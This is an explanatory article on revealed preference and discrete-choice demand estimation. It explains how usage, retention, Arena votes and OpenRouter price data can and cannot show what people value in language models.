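# Inferring what people value from aggregate usage behavior

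## What can behaviour reveal about what people value?

Companies, economists and people who evaluate artificial intelligence often estimate what the public values from what the public does. A video site counts the minutes people watch. An economist compares sales at different prices. A company that builds language models (AI systems that produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) looks at how much people use them, how many users return, and which of two answers users vote for. These records cover far more people than a survey could reach, and many involve customers giving up money for what they choose, which a questionnaire doesn't require. But the records only show behaviour, so using them to infer what people want, or what is good for them, requires a further assumption.

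Economists use the term revealed preference for the inference that a person who chose one available option over another prefers it. Technology companies rarely state this assumption, but Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025) argue in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech* that it underlies every target for engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, time spent, messages sent or daily visits. On their account, when YouTube optimizes for viewing time, it treats the time a user spends as time she wants to spend, and then treats what she wants as what is best for her. Economics has a precise test related to the first of these inferences but nothing comparable for the second.

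### Samuelson's idea and the consistency conditions

Paul Samuelson, an American economist, proposed the idea in 1938. Economists had long explained purchases by utility, an unobservable number representing how much a person gets out of a bundle of goods. By the 1930s many claimed to have dropped the concept, but Samuelson still found "vestigial traces" of it in the most modern work. He wanted a theory that needed only prices and purchases.

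*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains how purchases reveal preferences. If a consumer buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the bundle she bought. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she never reveal the opposite preference between the same two bundles.

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears. In the first week, apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she buys four apples and one pear for $9. One apple and four pears would have cost $6. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and four pears for $9, when four apples and one pear would have cost $6. Her first purchase implies that she strictly prefers the bundle with more apples, since the other would have left her $3 to spend on more fruit. Her second purchase implies the reverse. Together, the purchases rule out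 only that she followed one fixed ranking in which more fruit is better. Her tastes may have changed during the week, she may have been shopping for a neighbour, or she may take a high price as a sign of good fruit.

Reversals can also run through longer chains, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 rules these out. Both Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the researcher knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat, in 1967, worked with what a researcher actually has, a finite list of purchases, and Hal Varian in 1982 gave the resulting condition the name it now carries, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. To write it down, let $x^t$ be the bundle the consumer bought on occasion $t$ and $p^t$ the prices she faced. She reveals a preference for $x^t$ over $x^s$ if

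$$p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x^s,$$

that is, if $x^s$ cost no more at the time, and a strict preference if it cost less. The axiom holds when no chain of revealed preferences leads from one bundle to another that she elsewhere strictly prefers to the first.

### What Afriat proved

A shopper who breaks the axiom cannot be maximizing any utility function that rises with the amount of each good. Afriat proved that, conversely, if her purchases satisfy the axiom, then there is a continuous, rising utility function for which every bundle she bought was the best she could afford.

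The proof builds the function out of the purchase record. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, show that consistency is equivalent to the existence of a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases,

$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

One can read $u^t$ as the utility of the bundle $x^t$ and $\lambda^t$ as the utility of one more dollar then. A computer can quickly find such numbers or show that none exist. The utility of any bundle $x$, including bundles the shopper never bought, is then the smallest value of $u^t + \lambda^t p^t \cdot (x - x^t)$ across all $t$.

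Afriat's construction uses only prices and quantities, so it doesn't depend on how the shopper's life is going. A smoker who buys a pack a day whatever it costs, and spends the rest of his money sensibly, passes the test. The function that fits his purchases puts a high value on cigarettes, even if he wishes every morning that he could quit. The theorem shows only that he acts as if he were maximizing this function. That description is not unique, and Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* notes that a finite record may leave open even the order in which a person ranks the options. Samuelson kept description and welfare apart in a 1937 paper on how people weigh the present against the future, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed."

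The test also relies more on assumptions from outside the data than its formality suggests. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without the assumption that more is better, every possible record passes, because a consumer who is indifferent among all bundles might buy anything. The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued more broadly that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something external to them, such as the chooser's aims or norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who is offered the last apple in the basket and politely takes nothing, but who would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Her choices look inconsistent, because adding an orange she does not want changes whether she takes the apple, but they make sense once we know that she considers it rude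 to take the last piece of fruit.

All of this concerns a single consumer, but usage statistics pool thousands or millions of people. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that even household spending data frequently conflict with the model of a single consumer, and that economists have turned to models in which several people with different tastes bargain with each other. For whole markets, economists usually treat each buyer's utility as partly random to the observer and estimate each product's average appeal from its share of sales.

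### Choice, quality and welfare

An analyst with such estimates may want to predict what people will choose, to find out which product is better, or to learn what leaves people better off. These questions can have very different answers. For example, a student with algebra homework will probably use the free app that came preinstalled on her phone, even though it gets one problem in five wrong. Another app, which costs ten dollars a month, is better because it almost never errs. But she has an exam coming up, so she would be best off working the problems herself, without either app.

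She will probably choose the free app. The paid app has higher quality, meaning that it does its task better by a standard independent of the user's choice, such as accuracy. Her welfare, meaning how well off she is, would be highest with neither app. A chart of downloads would rank the free app first, but it would not show which app has higher quality or what would be best for her. Behaviour, quality and welfare can also favour the same app. If both apps cost the same, she could check their answers against a key, and she only wanted to correct finished work, then her choice would be decent evidence of accuracy, and the accurate app would also be good for her.

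A firm deciding how many servers to rent next month needs to predict what people will use, but it doesn't need to know whether that use helps them. Problems arise when the same usage figures are also taken as a measure of welfare. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes the standard economic model, in which a person's preference ranking determines what she chooses, and helping her means moving her up that ranking. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) discusses three kinds of philosophical theory, which define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, as mental states such as happiness, or as a list of goods such as health, education and friendship. Economists frequently rely on the preference view and also assume that choices reliably reveal preferences. Together, these assumptions let them treat a choice as evidence of welfare without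 checking how the chooser fared.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that one preference ranking can both explain people's choices and measure their welfare, even for people who never act on impulse. People act on concern for others, views about justice, and loyalty to traditions. Someone who gives a month's pay to famine relief reveals a preference that is not mainly about her own welfare. A ranking has to include such preferences to explain people's choices, but then it no longer measures how well off they are.

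### Usage, retention and votes

The main evidence for language models is usage, retention (the share of a group of users who are still active after a given time) and votes between pairs of answers. To read any of these as revealed preference, an analyst has to know who chose, what options they had and at what price.

| | Usage | Retention | Pairwise votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the record | Accounts that sent requests, with heavy users counting most | Accounts that began in a given period | Visitors who decided to vote |
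| What else they could have done | Use any rival product, or none | Leave for a rival, or stop altogether | Prefer the other answer, call a tie, or reject both |
| What they paid | A price per unit of text, a subscription, or nothing | The same; leaving may also cost effort | Nothing |
| What is missing | Whether the output was any good | Why people stayed or left | What became of the answer afterwards |

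OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from users and software developers to models from many companies, is among the largest public sources of data on usage. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. A token is the unit of text, roughly a short word, in which the industry counts and bills use. This traffic is a useful record of choice because users pick the model themselves, from more than 300 on offer in 2025, and use it for their own work. The researchers had the time, model, token count and similar details of each request, but not the text, so they could not judge the quality of the answers. Their counts include the tokens a model produces as well as those it receives, so a model that gives longer answers registers more use per question. Some accounts belong to whole organizations, and when a developer chooses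 a model for an app, the people who read its answers may have had no say.

Having many models to choose from also does not mean that people compare them. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8 percent of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data, and the median application sent all its tokens to one. Logs from a single company are even more limited, because they omit what the same people asked of rival products. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, for example, presents a study of 1.5 million conversations from a product that then had 700 million weekly users. According to the HBS AI Institute, automated methods let the researchers study what people used ChatGPT for without reading any messages.

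Retention has one advantage over a first purchase as evidence of what people value, because people who return know what they are returning to. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some early groups of users stayed with a model far longer than later groups, and attributed this to a close fit between the model and what those users needed. That explanation is reasonable, but the record contains only dates of activity, which would look the same whether customers stayed because they were delighted or because they had not got round to switching.

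On Arena, the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes between them. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform chooses the pair, the visitor may continue the conversation before voting, and the names appear only after the vote. Visitors pay nothing, and a model's reputation can't sway them because they don't know which model wrote which answer. The analyst also knows exactly which two answers the visitor saw, which usage logs almost never show. The site then uses a statistical model of pairwise contests to turn the votes into a ranking.

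It is harder to learn about the voters themselves. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) observes that the votes reflect people's decisions both to visit the site and to vote once there. In its sample of about 128,000 English-language votes, roughly a third named no winner (17 percent were ties and 15 percent rejected both answers). Each request received a single vote, so no two people judged the same pair of answers. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which used about 136,000 Arena votes from 2025, had no demographic information about the voters and could group them only by the language in which they wrote. Voters also judge answers on the spot. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a similar French site, notes that rankings built from such votes measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy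 or technical capability.

### When two stories fit the same data

More data would help with some of these gaps but not others. Economists describe the difference in terms of identification, meaning whether even unlimited data could single out one explanation among those that fit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, introduce the problem with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping that someone will take it away, and the empty bowl is consistent with both.

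In their model of online browsing, after each post or video a user still wants more with some probability, and once she has had enough, she gets no value from further items in that session. Each item also has some probability of pulling her into the next one on impulse, and she leaves when she has had enough and feels no pull. Suppose, for illustration, that Ann still wants more 90 percent of the time and feels the pull 50 percent of the time, while Beth wants more 50 percent of the time and feels the pull 90 percent of the time. On average, Ann sees ten items she wanted and one she did not, while Beth sees two she wanted and nine she did not. Both average eleven items, and because swapping the two probabilities doesn't change how session lengths are distributed, a platform could not tell the two users apart from session lengths alone, however many sessions it recorded. Beth will also keep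 coming back if she likes her two items enough to make up for the other nine. Asking both users when they had wanted to stop would reveal the difference.

A product can be popular for reasons other than quality, and impulse is only one of them. A language model that holds a large share of usage for a year may be the best one available, but it may also be the cheapest, or the one that a popular app lists first, so that people never looked further down. Its customers may have built their routines around it and stopped comparing it with others. Its answers may also have a tidy layout and a confident tone that please readers whether or not the content is right.

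## How are market shares turned into estimates of value?

A cheap product can outsell a better one, so to measure how much people like a product, economists have to separate the effect of its price from that of everything else about it. They usually do this with a discrete-choice model, in which each person picks the option with the highest utility. The economist Daniel McFadden began working on the standard version in the 1960s. In the 1970s he tested it by forecasting how many commuters would ride a train line that had not yet opened.

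### Utility with a random part

McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that economists then had no theory for yes-or-no choices such as whether to take the train. He started from the idea that tastes differ, so when the fare rises, some people switch from the train to the car and the rest don't change what they do. A researcher who can't see individual tastes can still model the probability that a person chooses each option.

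In the model, person $i$ gets utility

$$U_{ij} = V_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

from option $j$. The systematic part $V_j$ depends on things the researcher can compare across options, such as cost and travel time. The random part $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers whatever else matters to this person, for example that her office happens to be next to the station. It is random only to the researcher, and she may know exactly why she takes the train.

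McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, set out the version that economists call logit. If the random parts are independent across people and options, and all follow one particular bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution), then the probability of choosing option $j$ is

$$P_j = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}.$$

Under the logistic curve, two options with equal systematic utility each get half of the choices, and an option whose systematic utility is one unit higher than the other's gets 73 percent. The curve's main advantage is its simple formula, since most other curves require researchers to approximate an integral by computer.

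The train line was San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART). The official 1973 forecast was that it would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed travellers before the line opened, fitted the model to their existing choices, and forecast 6.3 percent. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. But McFadden wrote that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using the bus. These errors happened to offset each other, so the accurate total was only weak evidence that the team had understood what commuters cared about.

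### Working back from shares

McFadden's team interviewed individuals, but researchers often have only sales totals. Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, proposed using the model to work backwards from observed market shares to the utilities that would produce them. This gives each product's mean utility, $\delta_j$, the average appeal, price included, that would explain its share. The shares have to include the outside option, which is choosing none of the products studied.

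With the mean utility of the outside option set to zero, the logit formula makes the ratio of product $j$'s share $s_j$ to the outside share $s_0$ equal to $e^{\delta_j}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\delta_j = \ln s_j - \ln s_0.$$

If 30 percent of people in a market buy product A at \$1, 20 percent buy product B at \$10, and 50 percent buy neither, then A has a mean utility of $\delta_A = \ln(0.30/0.50) = -0.51$ and B has $\delta_B = \ln(0.20/0.50) = -0.92$. A has the higher mean utility, but it is also nine dollars cheaper. To compare the products apart from price, we add back the utility that buyers lose by paying. If each dollar paid lowers utility by $\alpha$, the appeal of product $j$ apart from its price $p_j$ is $\delta_j + \alpha p_j$.

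| Price sensitivity $\alpha$, per dollar | A's appeal apart from price | B's appeal apart from price | How much more B is worth than A, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.49 | −0.72 | −\$11.27 |
| 0.045 | −0.47 | −0.47 | about \$0 |
| 0.10 | −0.41 | 0.08 | \$4.95 |

The ranking flips once $\alpha$ passes about 0.045, the gap in mean utility (0.405) divided by the gap in price (\$9). If buyers hardly notice price, A must be the more attractive product because it sells more, but if they care a lot about price, B must be more attractive because it still sells 20 percent at ten times the price. The same shares and prices fit both accounts, so shares alone can't show which product is better. Researchers have to estimate $\alpha$ separately, from price changes unrelated to a product's appeal.

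Even with the right $\alpha$, the remainder measures appeal rather than accuracy or performance. In *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) applied the inversion to nearly every car model sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990. In their simplest regression, price and measured features such as size, power and fuel economy explained only 39 percent of the variation in mean utility. The other 61 percent came from unmeasured factors, which they say include style, prestige, reputation and past experience. A well-known brand therefore raises a car's estimated appeal just as a better gearbox does.

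### The zero point, the scale and the size of the market

People would make the same choices if every option, including buying nothing, gained five units of utility, or if every utility, including its random part, doubled. No amount of choice data can therefore reveal the level or scale of utility. Researchers set the level by giving the outside option, buying nothing, a utility of zero, and set the scale by fixing the spread of the random part.

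A's score of −0.51 means only that A is, on average, somewhat less appealing than buying nothing, in units set by how much unobserved tastes vary. Scores from different markets or years may not be comparable. For example, if a good free alternative appears outside the data, fewer people will buy A or B, and both scores will fall although neither product has changed. Dividing by $\alpha$ removes the arbitrary scale, so the last column of the table is in dollars.

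Researchers usually have to guess the share of people who bought nothing, because a shop knows how many boxes of cereal it sold but not how many it might have sold. *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand* (Nevo, 2000) describes setting the potential market for breakfast cereal at one serving per person per day, and mentions a study of computers that used the number of office workers. Nevo advises researchers to try other market sizes and see whether their results change. *Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares* (Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey of 29 papers in leading economics journals, of which 24 relied on ad hoc assumptions about market size and only five checked how much those assumptions mattered.

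How much the assumed number of potential customers matters depends on the question. Suppose that in the example 30 people bought A and 20 bought B, and the analyst assumes 200 potential customers instead of 100. The mean utilities drop to −1.61 and −2.01, but the gap between them is still 0.41, so the ranking of A and B is the same at any given $\alpha$. Predictions about people leaving the market do change. If A got slightly more expensive, the logit model predicts that 71 percent of the buyers A lost would buy nothing with 100 potential customers, and 88 percent with 200.

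Bugni and colleagues propose that the analyst state a range for the outside share, and their method then returns ranges for price sensitivity and the other estimates. In their numerical example, a narrow range for the outside share still gave informative results. *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (Rodrigues, 2026) instead derives a model of individual choice that needs no assumed market size, as long as some potential customers always buy nothing. Neither approach would help much in estimating, from a log of language-model requests, how many people considered using a model and decided against it, because the log has no entries for them.

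### Why plain logit gets switching wrong

Plain logit implies that if A disappeared, its buyers would split between B and buying nothing in proportion to the existing shares, 20 to 50, raising B's share from 20 to 29 percent. The prediction is the same whether B is almost a copy of A or has nothing in common with it. This follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on those two options. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

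Plain logit assumes that each person's random tastes are independent across products, so knowing that someone bought a BMW doesn't help predict which other cars she would like. Berry and colleagues point out that if a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes had equal market shares, the model would predict that raising the price of a BMW sends equal numbers of buyers to each. The assumption also distorts estimates of profit, because how far a firm can price above cost depends on how similar its rivals' products are. Using plain logit, the researchers estimated nearly the same markup over cost for every car, from \$4,630 for a BMW to \$4,805 for a Chevrolet Cavalier.

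One remedy is to let the random tastes for different products be correlated, as Wise and Hausman did. But a hundred products have 4,950 pairs, each with its own correlation, which is far too many to estimate from sales totals. A second remedy is to sort the products into groups beforehand, such as children's cereals and health cereals, and allow more switching within a group than between groups. As Nevo notes, the groups are often debatable, and within each group people still switch to the other products in proportion to their market shares.

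### Letting tastes differ

Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes assumed instead that people differ in how much they value particular features. In their model, often called BLP after its authors, the utility of product $j$ to person $i$ is roughly

$$U_{ij} = \delta_j + \sum_k \sigma_k \nu_{ik} x_{jk} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $x_{jk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the product, $\nu_{ik}$ is how far this person's taste for the feature departs from the average, and $\sigma_k$ is how widely such tastes vary. Economists call these varying tastes random coefficients. Someone who owns a large, powerful car probably likes size and power more than most people do. If its price goes up, she is therefore more likely than the average buyer to choose another large, powerful car. The researchers also used census survey data on incomes, so that a given price could weigh less on richer households.

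The simple formula for mean utility no longer works, because each product's share is now an average over people with different tastes. A computer handles this by simulating many consumers. For given values of the $\sigma_k$, it starts with a guess at the mean utilities, calculates the shares they imply, and adjusts each guess by

$$\delta_j^{\text{new}} = \delta_j^{\text{old}} + \ln s_j^{\text{observed}} - \ln s_j^{\text{predicted}}.$$

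A product that sells better in reality than in the simulation gets a higher score, and the process repeats until the simulated shares match the real ones. Berry and colleagues proved that this process reaches the same answer from any first guess.

The full model's results were much more plausible. For 1990 cars, the researchers estimated that a \$1,000 increase in the price of a Mazda 323, a small car, would raise sales of the Nissan Sentra, Ford Escort and Chevrolet Cavalier by 0.7 to 0.8 percent each and sales of the larger Honda Accord by 0.1 percent, with almost no effect on sales of the BMW 735i. Estimated markups ranged from \$801 for the Mazda to \$10,975 for the BMW. Plain logit implied that about 90 percent of the people who gave up a given car would buy no new car at all. The full model's figures were lower, but the researchers still thought them a bit large.

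When tastes vary, the average can wrongly suggest that people don't care about a feature. The average taste for fuel economy was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but tastes varied a great deal. Ten percent more miles per dollar of petrol would have raised sales of the Mazda, Sentra and Escort by about 10 percent, while leaving demand for the least efficient cars roughly unchanged or slightly lower.

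A researcher can't tell from a single set of market shares how much tastes vary. Suppose half of the customers for A and B want something basic and half want something advanced. In the first half, 50 percent buy A, 2 percent buy B and 48 percent buy neither. In the second half, the figures are 10, 38 and 52 percent. The overall shares are again 30, 20 and 50 percent. But if A disappeared and the logit formula held within each half, B's share would rise only to 23 percent, not 29, because most of A's buyers are in the first half, where few people want B. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher needs to see what people do when their options change, for instance when A leaves the market or a close rival enters. Berry and colleagues had twenty years of data, with between 72 and 150 car models on sale each year, and reported that it was much harder to separate average tastes from their spread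 when they used a single year.

Researchers usually also assume a shape for the distribution of tastes, most often a normal curve. Berry and Haile (2010), in *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets Using Market Level Data*, studied what market-level data can establish without such assumptions. In *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets* (2016), they wrote that the main requirement is instruments, meaning variables that shift prices or market shares but are unrelated to the products' unmeasured appeal. Data on individual buyers reduce the number of instruments needed. In the car study, the instruments included the features of rival models, because a car with many close competitors should have a lower markup. This works only if measured features are unrelated to unmeasured appeal, which Berry and colleagues described as a strong assumption. A carmaker that improves its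 styling whenever it adds horsepower would violate it.

### From demand to dollars

Once researchers have estimated demand, they can ask how much the available products are worth to people. Consumer surplus is the most that people would have paid for what they chose, minus what they did pay. The French engineer Jules Dupuit described the idea in 1844 with the example of a toll bridge. For the logit model, the lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* give a compact formula for the expected surplus per person. With the outside option at zero, it becomes

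$$E[CS] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\Big(1 + \sum_j e^{\delta_j}\Big) + C.$$

The logarithm is the utility a person can expect from the best of her options, and dividing by $\alpha$, the utility of one more dollar, converts it into money. The constant $C$ is unknown, so only differences between two situations are meaningful. At $\alpha = 0.10$, having A and B available instead of neither is worth \$6.93 per person. Taking away B alone would cost an average of \$2.23 per person, including those who never buy it. At $\alpha = 0.02$ the loss would be \$11.16, so the uncertainty about price sensitivity that made the ranking ambiguous also makes the estimated value of B vary by a factor of five.

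In plain logit, the term inside the logarithm equals one divided by the outside share, which is the share of people who buy nothing. The value of a whole market therefore depends only on the price sensitivity and the outside share, and the outside share is often assumed. With 100 potential customers, A and B together are worth \$693 at $\alpha = 0.10$. With 200 potential customers and the same sales, they are worth \$575.

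The random part of utility can make estimates include value that doesn't exist. If a firm sold a relabelled copy of A beside the original at the same price, the formula would add \$2.62 per person, because it treats the copy as a new product that some people might like better. Random coefficients reduce this problem, but some of it remains as long as the model keeps an independent random taste for every product.

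McFadden (2017), in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, shows that the random part also affects who appears to gain. In a simulated market, a price-fixing agreement has raised the price of a tablet computer from \$90 to \$110. Ending the agreement is worth about \$10 per person on average, whatever one assumes about the random part. But when that part is large, people who were already buying at \$110 gain about \$20 each if their random tastes are lasting traits, and only about \$12 if they draw new tastes when the price changes. Data on a single choice per person can't show which assumption is right, so the average gain is more reliable than the estimates of how it is divided.

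Converting value to money is simplest when an extra dollar is worth the same to a person before and after the change. Otherwise, several reasonable definitions of the gain give different answers, though in the tablet example they differed by only about a cent. Adding up gains across people counts a dollar to a poor household the same as a dollar to a rich one.

When a product is free, there may be no price sensitivity to divide by. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, fitted a random-coefficients model to votes on Arena, which is free to use, and estimated that consumer surplus from language models rose by 38 to 54 percent between July 2024 and July 2025. Caoui converted this increase to \$37 to \$53 per user per month using a starting value of \$98 from a survey of American users, so the dollar amounts depend directly on the survey as well as the votes. Fradkin and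 colleagues, who treated a vote that both answers were bad as the outside option, reported their results as predicted win rates, which don't require a price.

Measuring welfare this way also requires that people considered all the options in the model, since someone who never heard of B did not reject it. Their choices must also have turned out as they expected. McFadden distinguishes decision-utility, which guides the choice, from experienced-utility, which is how well it turns out. The two can differ because people misjudge a product or the odds of some event, act on passing whims, or fail to foresee that they will form a habit. If A turned out to be worth \$4 less to each buyer than expected, the market shares would be the same, but the average surplus in the example would be \$5.73 instead of \$6.93, since 30 percent of people buy A.

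McFadden sees a case for respecting people's choices, rather than using experienced utility as the standard, when they are well informed and can insure themselves against bad luck. This is partly because compensating every bad outcome would encourage carelessness. The case is weaker when people are poorly informed, and correcting the estimate then takes evidence from outside the market. For health insurance, McFadden describes inferring people's expected medical spending from their choice of plan and comparing it with the actual distribution of medical costs. The difference gives an estimate of how much they lose by misjudging.

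## When does usage follow price rather than quality?

Comparing sales of expensive and cheap products usually makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Better products tend to cost more, and their quality attracts buyers, which partly offsets the effect of the higher price. Economists call this bias price endogeneity.

Suppose each extra dollar lowers a product's mean utility by 0.10, but products that cost a dollar more also tend to have 0.08 more appeal of a kind the analyst hasn't measured. When she compares products, she sees mean utility fall by only 0.02 per dollar. In general, if $\alpha$ is the true price sensitivity, $p$ the price and $\xi$ the unmeasured appeal, a simple regression of mean utility on price gives approximately

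$$\hat\alpha \approx \alpha - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}.$$

An analyst who used 0.02 in the earlier example would rank product A above product B and mistake cheapness for quality.

The bias can be large. In their car study, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes first fitted a plain regression, which implied that for about two thirds of models, a 1 percent price rise would reduce sales by less than 1 percent. Carmakers could have earned more by raising the prices of those models, so it is hard to believe that they had left so many at those prices. After the researchers corrected for endogeneity, the share of such models fell to about 1 percent.

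### Price changes unrelated to quality

The correction relies on instruments, which are variables that shift prices but are unrelated to unmeasured appeal. Costs are the classic choice. Suppose the price of sugar jumps, cereal makers charge 10 percent more, and their sales drop by 15 percent. The price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity demanded when price rises by one percent, is about −1.5. This estimate assumes that sugar prices affect cereal sales only through cereal prices, and that the makers kept their recipes. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, because a company facing higher computing costs can also lower quality, for instance by running the same model with less precise arithmetic.

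Researchers often can't observe the cost of each product. Nevo's guide describes using the price of the same brand in other cities as an instrument, since that price should move with shared costs. A national advertising campaign would invalidate the instrument by raising demand in every city at once. The instrument also doesn't help with a language model that has one price everywhere.

The car study uses the features of rival cars as instruments, which works only if those features are unrelated to a car's own unmeasured appeal. This is more plausible for cars, which take years to design, than for language models, whose developers can respond to a rival's release within months.

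If several sellers offer an identical product, the analyst can compare their prices directly because the product's quality doesn't vary. She must assume that the sellers don't differ in other ways that buyers care about, or that she can adjust for those differences.

### One language model, many sellers

This last comparison is possible in the language-model market because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Any company with suitable computers can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are available only from the developer or companies it has contracts with.

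Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter, which lists competing sellers of the same model, and added company-level records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Using the OpenRouter data, they estimated

$$\ln Q_{imt} = \beta \ln P_{imt} + \text{seller's speed and limits} + \text{fixed effects} + \text{error},$$

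where $Q_{imt}$ is the number of tokens that seller $i$ processed with model $m$ on day $t$, $P_{imt}$ is its price and $\beta$ is the elasticity. Fixed effects are separate constants for each day, model or seller, which absorb everything that stays the same within that group. The researchers tried three sets of them on 32,539 observations.

| What the fixed effects absorb | Price elasticity | Standard error |
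|---|---|---|
| Differences between days | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| Differences between days and between models | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Everything about a model on a given day, and each seller's usual level for that model | −1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate compares sellers of different models, so it has the bias described above. Strong models cost more and attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. Giving each model its own constant limits the comparison mainly to sellers of the same model, and the elasticity nearly doubles. Under the first estimate, a 10 percent price cut would raise usage by 6 percent and reduce spending by about 5 percent. Under the second, the same cut would raise usage by 12 percent and spending by about 1 percent.

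Cheap sellers of a model might also be better in other respects, so the third version tests whether a seller gains tokens when its price falls relative to the other sellers' prices for that model. The estimate hardly changed, which suggests that lasting differences between sellers weren't distorting the second version's estimate much. Temporary differences could still distort the new estimate, for example if a seller cuts its price just as its service improves.

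This evidence can come only from open models, because prices for the same open model vary widely and change often. Different sellers of a closed model almost always charge the same price, so once the model has its own constant, there is almost no price variation left to study. We therefore can't use the −1.11 to estimate how many customers Anthropic would lose by raising the price of Claude.

Part of the measured response to price may come from OpenRouter's routing algorithm rather than from customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues point out that users can either pick a seller or leave the choice to the algorithm, which takes price into account. Automatic routing has since spread to more customers. Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*, announced that Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, had replaced its own router with OpenRouter's.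 That router chooses among more than 80 sellers using live measurements of each.

Even with the router's help, −1.11 is a weak response for an identical product. If customers cared only about price and checked it daily, a seller that undercut the rest would take nearly all the business. Some customers probably pay more for speed, reliability or a stricter privacy policy, and others may have chosen a seller once and never looked again. The regression adjusts for speed imperfectly, because heavy demand slows a seller down.

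### From switching sellers to using more

The researchers wanted the elasticity partly to test the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use raises total spending on it. This requires a market-wide elasticity more negative than −1. Their estimate is only slightly past −1 and, given its standard error, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to −1.5. The estimate also includes customers who switched sellers, so total usage must respond less to price. They concluded that the paradox was unlikely in the short run, but allowed that firms might respond more over several years.

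Long-run totals also have the endogeneity problem. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares one week in January 2026 with one in November. Paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, while the average price per token fell by 83 percent. These changes imply an elasticity of about −2.2 only if price caused all the growth, but models also improved and the service may have gained customers. The average price also falls whenever people switch to cheaper models, even if no seller changes its price. OpenRouter's own elasticity measure, given as a positive number, fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, so it probably doesn't measure a stable trait of buyers.

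The 2026 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, uses only the OpenRouter data. Its abstract covers the growth in supply, the fall in prices, the turnover among leading models and the differences between them, but not the elasticity, which the 2025 paper had called preliminary. The 2026 article also reports that each level of capability became much cheaper in 2025, but the average price firms paid per token stayed fairly stable because they used the savings to move to better models. asator quotes this passage at length in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

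### Paying for as much quality as the task needs

Demirer and colleagues measured capability with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from eight standard tests. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but 90 percent of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The average score also differed by task.

| Type of request | Average index score of the models used |
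|---|---|
| Programming | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.47 |
| Trivia | 0.37 |
| Translation | 0.32 |

Requests about search engine optimization went to models costing an average of \$1.40 per million input tokens, against \$0.17 for translation and \$0.16 for legal requests. The researchers concluded that the best models' extra capability often doesn't justify their price. This is plausible for translation, since a cheap model may already be good enough. The low figure for legal requests is less clearly a sign that users don't care about quality. A firm sorting a million old contracts and a lawyer checking one clause would both count as legal, and the firm's requests would dominate the average. What people pay is also only a lower bound on what a product is worth to them.

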